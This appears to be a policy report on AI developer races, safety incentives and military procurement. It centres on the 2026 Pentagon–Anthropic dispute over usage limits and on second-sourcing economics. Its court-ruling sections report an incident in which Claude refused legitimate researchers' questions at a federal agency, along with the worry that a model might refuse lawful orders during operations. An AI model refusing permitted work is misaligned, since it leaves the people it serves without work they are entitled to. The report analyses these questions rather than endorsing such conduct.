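Developers can also skimp on safety to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

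Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as more teams compete, because a team's own carelessness matters to it only if it wins. Each additional rival makes winning less likely, but the advantage of going slightly faster stays the same.

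The table applies the paper's formulas with enmity at 0.5. When μ is 1, a developer gains as much from dropping all precautions as from going from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is 5, capability matters much more.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
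| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams lowers the chance of disaster only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the runner-up, which tends to shrink as teams join.

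The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no buyer, but a simple change can add one. Suppose the prize is a government order, and the government adds w points to a team's score for each point of safety. Cutting safety by ε then raises the score by only (1 − w)ε, and the formula for teams that know nobody's capability becomes s = μ / (e × n × (1 − w)). With five teams and μ = 1, setting w to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, and setting w to 0.6 eliminates it. This assumes that the government measures safety perfectly and controls the whole prize. A developer that mainly wants to lead the commercial market would respond much less.

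### Later models

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that adding developers makes each race harder. Every lab in his model divides its computing power between research on capabilities, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least

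N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's potential gain. If one rule bound every lab, the threshold would be only r, because no lab could gain on the others. With Gan's figures, the threshold is a reduction of 8.3% a month for three racing labs and 0.25% for labs under a common rule.

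Two labs then put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three labs the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would devote 50%. He also assumes that adding labs doesn't change total risk if each lab does the same amount of research. If each new lab instead brings its own risk, each may slow down as more labs join, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

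Buying from another developer adds a lab to this race only if the government's orders attract a new developer or sustain one that would otherwise have given up.

Disclosure looks more useful when developers can react to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or stop at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The firms always race if the danger of getting ahead of that knowledge is low, and only restraint is stable if the danger is high. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide progress until it releases a product, because its rival learns too late to respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy often helps, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot react to one another. A buyer might therefore help vendors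 hold back by requiring them to disclose the capabilities of unreleased models, at least if the vendors learn about one another's progress.

None of these models includes a large buyer that tests products and can switch suppliers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) comes closer by including companies that build on a developer's model and want it to be safe because they bear some of the losses from failure. Competition among those companies generally leads to more investment in safety. This result is encouraging for a government that hires several integrators, but it offers little evidence about rivalry among developers, which the paper treats mainly as an extension.

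### Evidence from behaviour

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which they could move faster by choosing an unsafe option. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations that the players lacked, but the result suggests that buyers should watch a vendor that has just lost an order at least as closely as the leader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, and finds limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

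OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 are partial evidence that competition leaves developers some room for caution. The company paused work on its most capable models and shelved a planned release. The Pentagon, a large public customer, still went ahead with adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil at the end of August. But it had planned that addition long before and badly needed replacements for Claude. Pausing development of the next model also doesn't take anything away from people using the current one.

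The delay probably hurt OpenAI directly by postponing sales, and it made customers wait for a better model. Whether rivals gained is much less clear. Large organisations rarely change suppliers within weeks, so any loss of orders would take months to appear. The answer is also unclear in theory. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab leads its rivals to slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning, where N is the number of labs. Otherwise they speed up. The threshold is zero with two labs, three with three and eight with four, so a lab that slows down is more likely to make its rivals speed up when it has many of them.

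Even when rivals do slow down, one lab's restraint achieves little. In Gan's model of three labs, if one almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three labs.

### Slowing down together

Some developers have proposed to solve this by slowing down together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing capabilities progress so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics replied that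 government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

Executives give up nothing by supporting a joint slowdown until it begins. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge would collapse because each lab could gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful, but only where the danger is great enough and firms can see what their rivals are doing. A government that buys from several developers has mixed interests in a slowdown because it wants them to compete for its orders. An agreement among suppliers on how fast to improve their products may also raise competition-law concerns, though one limited to research pace and safety standards would be easier to defend than one that covered prices or output.

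The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. It sets no penalties for noncompliance and does not limit the pace of AI development. Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed, so the accord covers about half of the Pentagon's eight classified-network suppliers.

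### A safety floor for every bidder

A buyer can apply a safety floor to every bidder without waiting for developers to agree on one. A developer that skimps on the required work then loses its chance at the contract instead of gaining an advantage. Gan's figures suggest that a floor helps even if developers respond by racing harder. When every lab must put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, yet the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%. If a common rule also covered capability research, the chance would be about 4%. A procurement floor would reduce the risk less than either of these measures, because it covers only what the government buys unless developers apply it to all their products.

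A floor can also draw effort away from untested qualities. In the $10 million example, a floor that requires $5 million of work on the tested quality changes nothing. One that requires $8 million leaves $2 million for everything else, just as the smaller reward did. But bidders get no credit for exceeding a floor, so they have no reason to raise the tested score further at the expense of other work. For qualities that tests cannot measure, the buyer can instead require a process, such as giving independent testers several weeks of access before each major release.

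Minimum safety standards must also apply to the firm that can make the model safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests first and a specialist that then adapts its system, with minimum safety standards for either. A weak standard could backfire if, for example, the developer does less safety work because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The GSA's September 2026 clause carries some of this risk because it makes the contractor responsible even when another firm controls the model. A contractor that builds on another firm's model can filter its outputs but usually cannot retrain it.

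### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

An agency could test whether competition raises safety effort by writing two sets of safety tests of similar difficulty, publishing one and keeping the other secret. It would run both sets on every developer's models before announcing a competition and again a year later, then compare bidders with non-bidders to account for general progress. If competition raises safety effort overall, bidders should improve more than non-bidders on both sets. If it only shifts effort toward the published tests, bidders should improve more on those but no more, or even less, on the secret ones.

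The agency could also randomly vary the weight it gives to safety across many small orders, announcing each weight in advance. Varying the number of vendors would test the race models more directly, but this would be difficult on most American multiple-award contracts because every contract holder must get a fair opportunity to be considered for each order.

Evidence from inside the developers would also help. A buyer could ask each vendor how many days passed between the end of training and release, how many hours outside testers had with the system, and which faults it left unfixed. If testing time consistently shrinks after a rival releases a better model, that would be strong evidence that competition lowers safety effort, even if every system still passes the government's tests.

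## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Besides testing a model, a developer can try to make it safer through a usage policy, which forbids customers to use it for certain things. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two restrictions in Anthropic's policy, and each has since won a court ruling. Their dispute is the main evidence on how the number of suppliers affects a government's power over safety terms, although it involved much more than competition.

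### Two limits on Claude

When the dispute began, Claude was still the only model in classified use from the Pentagon's four original developers. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and draws mostly on facts the government did not dispute.

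Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

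In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause covering both the government and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and other personal data, then use a model to combine them into profiles of everyone in a city.

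The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials objected to a supplier having the final say. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the department, later told the court that Anthropic's executives had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

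### The breakdown of February 2026

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" wording to every department AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them.

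Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts and subcontracts. He might instead try to get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

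Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

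Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" on contract language, but no agreement followed. The department told its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The military still used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

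### The terms that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it updated on 2 March. The company says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, and a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Its wording and means of enforcement differ from Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
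|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many military and intelligence uses | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no deliberate domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
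| Technical control once in use | None | OpenAI runs and updates its own safety filters, in the cloud only |

Anthropic's limit on weapons applied regardless of the law, while OpenAI's contractual limit applies only where a law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The department writes that policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. The published clauses cite the department's directive on autonomous weapons with the date January 2023, but they contain no general statement that later changes to laws or policies don't affect the limit.

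OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. The restriction is an obstacle for a drone that may lose its radio link, but less of one for a weapon with a dependable connection. OpenAI also has security-cleared engineers working with the department and says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

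The March wording on surveillance is fairly close to what Anthropic wanted. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. It had therefore signed written limits with OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic over written limits. OpenAI's limits were probably easier for the department to accept because they mostly follow the law as the department understands it. OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer and told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

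No comparable text from Google's or xAI's classified agreements appears to be public. The Pentagon's May announcement, which covered both companies, mentioned only "lawful operational use". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either company asked for OpenAI's extra clauses or got them.

### The document on refusal rates

A developer can also limit use by training its model to refuse some requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document, version P00003 of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, provides for "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate page, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, shows that OpenAI agreed to a version numbered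 P00003.

OpenAI says the phrase came from a department draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it. A department spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. But the Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said the document was not final. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. The corresponding section of the 27 February agreement is blacked out.

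The document is good evidence that the department wanted a model that rarely refused requests, but weak evidence that OpenAI promised one. Judging by the date on the signature page, the department was seeking such a model from OpenAI before its talks with Anthropic broke down. It is reasonable for a military model to refuse somewhat less often than the consumer version of ChatGPT, which won't help prioritise targets for air strikes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told the Intercept that minimal refusal probably means few or no safeguards. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.

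### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under one of the two laws. That law is section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The challenge under the other law, section 3252 of title 10, went before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

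| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless error |
| Why the department acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

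Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law is about covert acts and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The department's case depended on a four-page memo that Michael wrote while negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

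Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The department offered no evidence of this and later argued instead that Anthropic might supply a new version it had secretly altered, although the department tests each new version before installing it. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, but said it treated Claude differently because it no longer trusted Anthropic.

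Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by seeking to make a public example of the company for criticising them. She noted that Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and that the government was still discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the department free to choose other suppliers.

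The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September a panel upheld the exclusion 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

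The majority based its argument on the meaning of the words in section 4713. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by CCIA, a computer industry association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so a supplier can be a risk simply because its model or contract blocks something the department needs.

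According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the majority also thought that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access to the installed model. This reasoning counters the point about access, which had hurt the government most in California, because soldiers whose software refuses a request are in the same danger whether the developer interfered that day or trained the model to refuse months earlier.

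Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, identifies two pieces of evidence behind the ruling. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Lin's order makes the evidence look less serious. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In what seems to be the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a contractor questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at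 stake.

In her dissent, Henderson argued that Congress wrote section 4713 to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. That reading could affect every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's filters might count as such a restriction if the department objected to them.

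The rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, but the judges also disagreed about why the department acted. Lin relied on officials' public attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and on the timing of the threats, which followed press coverage of the dispute. The D.C. Circuit pointed to the contract term that Anthropic had refused. Both could be partly true. The refused term explains why the department stopped buying Claude, and anger at the company's publicity helps explain why it tried to cut Anthropic off from so many other customers.

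### The appeal

For now, defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere, and Anthropic can still sell to other agencies, according to MeriTalk. Lawyers differ on how far the exclusion already binds contractors. The National Law Review advises them to treat it as already in effect, while Steptoe points out that the department has not posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly.

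On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, preferably with all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also objected that it had no hearing before the designation, and repeated its claim of retaliation. Foretek (2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad importance.

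The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

Michael also said on CNBC that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms prevent customers from using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two Lin described, so Michael may have been referring to Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

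### Whether dependence endangered operations

The Pentagon had a real problem if it relied on one model for classified work and that model might refuse a lawful order. This risk explains why officials wanted to remove the limits or replace Claude. It also explains the threat to use the Defense Production Act, since the government doesn't need to compel the supply of a product it can easily replace. Michael's point about contractors adds to the case. If a contractor builds weapons software on Claude, Anthropic's limits apply to that software even if headquarters can use ChatGPT.

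But the usual way to reduce dependence on one supplier is to add another. If one model refuses an officer's request, the officer can try another, provided the department has both ready on the same network. Expelling Anthropic before the replacements were fully in place risked the kind of interruption that officials said they feared. Concern about dependence also cannot explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude.

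The OpenAI agreement is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. OpenAI kept control of filters that it can update while the department is using its models, whereas Anthropic had no such control over Claude Gov, so in principle OpenAI was better able to interrupt an operation. The department may have thought OpenAI less likely to do so, but that is a judgement about one company's intentions, and neither company's agreement shows that the department had a backup.

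### How rivals change the bargain

Hegseth's remark about "many other vendors" suggests that competition gave the department power to reject Anthropic's limits. A simple calculation shows how. Let d be what the limits cost the department, q the amount by which the best rival without those limits is worse than Claude, and k the cost of switching. If Anthropic won't give way, the department gains by leaving when

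d > q + k

Suppose the limits cost the department $10 million a year, the rival is otherwise worth $5 million a year less than Claude, and switching costs $3 million a year when spread over the contract. The department then gains $2 million a year by leaving. If the rival insists on the same limits, the department loses $8 million a year by leaving. With no rival, it would leave only if the limits cost more than Claude was worth without them. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the department has less reason to leave over a limit that other capable suppliers share.

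A limit on use is less likely to last when the buyer has more suppliers to choose from, because the buyer needs only one that doesn't insist on it. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of insisting on a particular limit, whatever the others do. With one developer, the limit survives 80% of the time. With four, the chance that they all insist is 41%, and with eight it is 17%. Having more suppliers also helps a buyer that wants stricter safety terms, because it needs only one good supplier to accept them.

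Events in February 2026 fit this account only partly. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and by May several companies had agreed to the department's terms of lawful use. But Anthropic kept its limits, and the department lost access to a model it admired. The department also accepted a narrower form of those limits from OpenAI. Its urgent need for a replacement may even have given OpenAI more bargaining power when the two added the clause on surveillance.

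Competition alone also doesn't explain the designation. A buyer with good alternatives can let a contract end, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. The designation made refusal more damaging by threatening Anthropic's sales to other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It was able to refuse partly because it had so much other business. In November it raised $81.3 billion in a record share sale, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would probably have accepted the clause.

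The threat may also affect negotiations with other suppliers. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the threat would discourage experts from debating the risks openly. A government that buys from several developers has more companies to ask about what their models cannot safely do, but those companies could become less willing to tell it.

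### Who should set the limits

Many of the department's supporters care more about who is in charge than about how many suppliers it has. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the September ruling that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor essential to military missions creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Voters cannot remove the head of Anthropic as they can a president. Khlaaf, who worries about weaker safeguards, also objects to companies making decisions about war that belong to states.

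This principle explains why the department refused to rule out two things it said it did not want to do. If officials promise a supplier not to do something, the supplier gets a say in what the promise means. Amodei accepted much of the principle and said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The principle that elected government should set the limits leaves open what happens when the law is missing or out of date. Elected government includes Congress, but under an "all lawful uses" clause the executive's lawyers mostly decide what is lawful, often in secret. The department can also change its policy on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress. The principle is a stronger justification for ending a contract than for trying to stop other companies from dealing with the supplier.

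Anthropic's two limits also raise different issues, and the one on weapons was largely a claim about reliability. An aircraft maker can set a maximum load without taking control of the air force's operations, and it knows things about the aircraft that the buyer needs to know. But an air force can exceed the load in an emergency, whereas the department would have broken its contract by ignoring Anthropic's limit. A better contract might forbid using Claude in the weapons at issue until it passes a test that both sides have agreed in advance, but let a named senior official override the ban in an emergency and report it to Congress.

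Testing Claude cannot determine how much the government should know about its citizens. If Congress banned the bulk analysis of purchased personal data, for instance, the ban would cover every model the department uses, and an "all lawful uses" clause would no longer permit that analysis. Without such a law, Americans' protection will depend partly on which developer's model an agency uses.

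## What a second supplier costs and what switching costs

When Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, the Pentagon's other three original developers had no models in classified use. Replacing Claude then took more than seven months. The Pentagon could have avoided much of that delay by keeping a second model ready, but it would have had to pay for that model every year, whether or not it was needed. Defence buyers have faced the same choice for decades with missiles and aircraft engines.

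### Splitting a production run

A second source is a supplier that a buyer qualifies to deliver a product it already buys from another supplier. For example, General Dynamics originally built the airframe of the Tomahawk cruise missile, and McDonnell Douglas built its guidance system. From 1982 the Pentagon arranged for both companies to produce complete missiles so that they could compete for shares of each order.

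Splitting an order usually makes each missile more expensive to build. Factories get better with practice, and two factories get less practice each than one would. On a 90% learning curve, the average cost of everything a factory has built falls by 10% each time its total output doubles. After n units it is

average cost = cost of the first unit × n^(log₂ 0.9)

If average cost falls by 10% each time output doubles, a factory that builds 500 missiles has an average cost 1/0.9 = 1.11 times that of a factory that builds 1,000. Splitting an order for 1,000 missiles equally between two suppliers therefore raises the cost by 11%, and competition must cut prices by 10% for the buyer to break even.

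| Learning curve | Extra cost, equal split from the start | Price cut needed | Extra cost, second supplier joins halfway | Price cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 8% |
| 90% | 11% | 10% | 21% | 17% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 57% | 36% |

In the last two columns, the first supplier builds half the missiles before the buyer splits the rest equally between the two suppliers. The second supplier starts with no experience, so adding it late costs much more than adding it early. Sharing drawings and know-how would reduce the extra cost, but the sharing also costs money.

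A second supplier also adds set-up costs. If one factory could build the whole order for $1 billion and a second needs $50 million for tooling and trial missiles, the price cut needed to break even on a 90% learning curve rises from 10% to 14.5%. Researchers at IDA, an institute that advises the Pentagon, point out that when the government needs only a few units, as with most satellites, a single contract for development and production may be the only real option.

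### What the theory predicts

A second supplier can help a buyer who does not know what the product costs to make. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a developer that builds the first batch of a weapon and then bids against a second source for the rest. The government can also buy an alternative system that costs more. Suppose the new missile costs either $1 million or $1.4 million, only the developer knows which, and the alternative costs $1.5 million. A developer with low costs is tempted to claim high ones. Under the best contract, the government stops buying the new missile if the developer reports high costs, and buys the alternative instead. This wastes $100,000 a missile when the developer's costs really are high, but it makes exaggerating them unprofitable.

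Anton and Yao's *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (1989) examines auctions where suppliers can bid for the whole order or for half. Suppliers in these auctions may coordinate on a high price without communicating. Suppose each of two firms could fill the whole order for $100 million or half of it for $45 million, because the product is cheaper to make in small factories. If the buyer insists on one winner, competition pushes the price down to about $100 million. If the buyer allows a split, both firms can ask $110 million for the whole and $55 million for half. The buyer takes two halves, and each firm earns $10 million. Neither gains by undercutting, since winning the whole order at just under $110 million would earn no more. The buyer pays about $10 million more than it would with one winner, even though splitting the order lowers the total production cost by $10 million.

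This arrangement fails when production has a learning curve, because making half an order then costs more than half as much as making all of it. Each firm would rather underbid its rival and win the whole order. So a buyer who wants two suppliers for such a product usually has to insist on them and accept the higher cost.

Splitting an award can raise or lower what suppliers invest. A process that saves $20,000 a missile is worth $20 million to a firm that builds 1,000 missiles but only $10 million to a firm that builds 500, so a firm with a smaller share has less reason to invest. But a firm that expects to lose a winner-take-all contest may invest nothing, and a guaranteed share gives it sales over which to recover the money. Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, found that a developer that expects to lose part of its production to a rival also has less to gain from the original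 research needed to invent a good weapon, and that this is often enough to make a single supplier the better choice.

Later work is more favourable to a second supplier under some conditions. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* models two rounds of buying and finds that splitting the first order sometimes lowers the expected total cost when suppliers learn by producing and must pay to enter. Alcalde and Dahm propose an auction that divides the order between the two best bidders according to their bids and uses the rejected bids to cap the price. It can cost less than an ordinary auction for one supplier, but only if the rejected bidders are competitive. A government using this auction to buy from two frontier developers would therefore need a competitive bid from at least one more.

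### Measurements on missiles

The main evidence comes from tactical missiles. The effect is hard to measure because the Pentagon did not choose at random which missiles got a second supplier. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, found that the Pentagon added one more often after the first supplier had shown quality-control problems, and where suppliers would have found it difficult to collude tacitly. Failure to reduce costs did not drive the decision. After correcting for this selection, he found that dual sourcing significantly lowered the government's costs.

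His earlier version, *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (2000), shows more uneven results. A second supplier produced no apparent savings for simple missiles. For complex ones, it sped up learning but sacrificed economies of scale, and on average unit costs were lower only by the seventh year. Lyon left open whether the lower unit costs made up for the cost of transferring the technology and any loss of research effort.

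There is also contrary evidence. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a Virginia Tech paper, found that all four missile programmes it examined lost money on dual sourcing, partly because of the factories' production rates. Four programmes are too few to outweigh Lyon's larger dataset, but they are a reason for caution about the savings that earlier studies had reported.

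### Two engines for one fighter, and one for another

In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the F-15 and F-16 fighters. Its F100 engine stalled in flight and wore out too quickly, and the Air Force complained that the company was slow to fix it. The Air Force then paid General Electric to adapt an engine it had developed for the B-1 bomber. In February 1984 the Air Force gave General Electric about three-quarters of the next year's order and Pratt & Whitney the rest. It decided the split again each year after that.

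The Air Force gained more than better prices. Both companies had to commit to prices several years ahead and offer long warranties, under which they paid for some failures that the Air Force used to pay for. Pratt & Whitney also produced a more durable F100 with far fewer stalls. It had begun some of these improvements before the first split, but it already knew that a rival was coming.

The GAO told Congress in 2007 that Air Force data from the first four years of competition showed savings of about 21% over the engines' lifetimes. That figure depends on the Air Force's estimate of what it would have paid a single supplier, a price nobody could observe. The second engine was also unusually cheap to obtain because the bomber programme had already paid for much of the design.

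The GAO had reviewed this history because of the F-35, for which the Pentagon was also funding a second engine, the F136 from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. The Pentagon wanted to cancel it. The GAO estimated that continuing the competition would cost another $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and that savings of 10.3% to 12.3% would recover the money. It thought savings of that size were reasonable to expect, but Pentagon leaders considered them too uncertain to justify a definite cost. They cancelled the engine in 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion on it.

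Cancelling the second engine also left the fleet with no alternative. After one F-35's engine caught fire in June 2014, the Pentagon grounded every F-35 for about two weeks because they all had the same type of engine. With two types, it could probably have kept part of the fleet flying. The GAO's break-even figure covered only money, so it didn't include this benefit.

### From one cloud supplier to four

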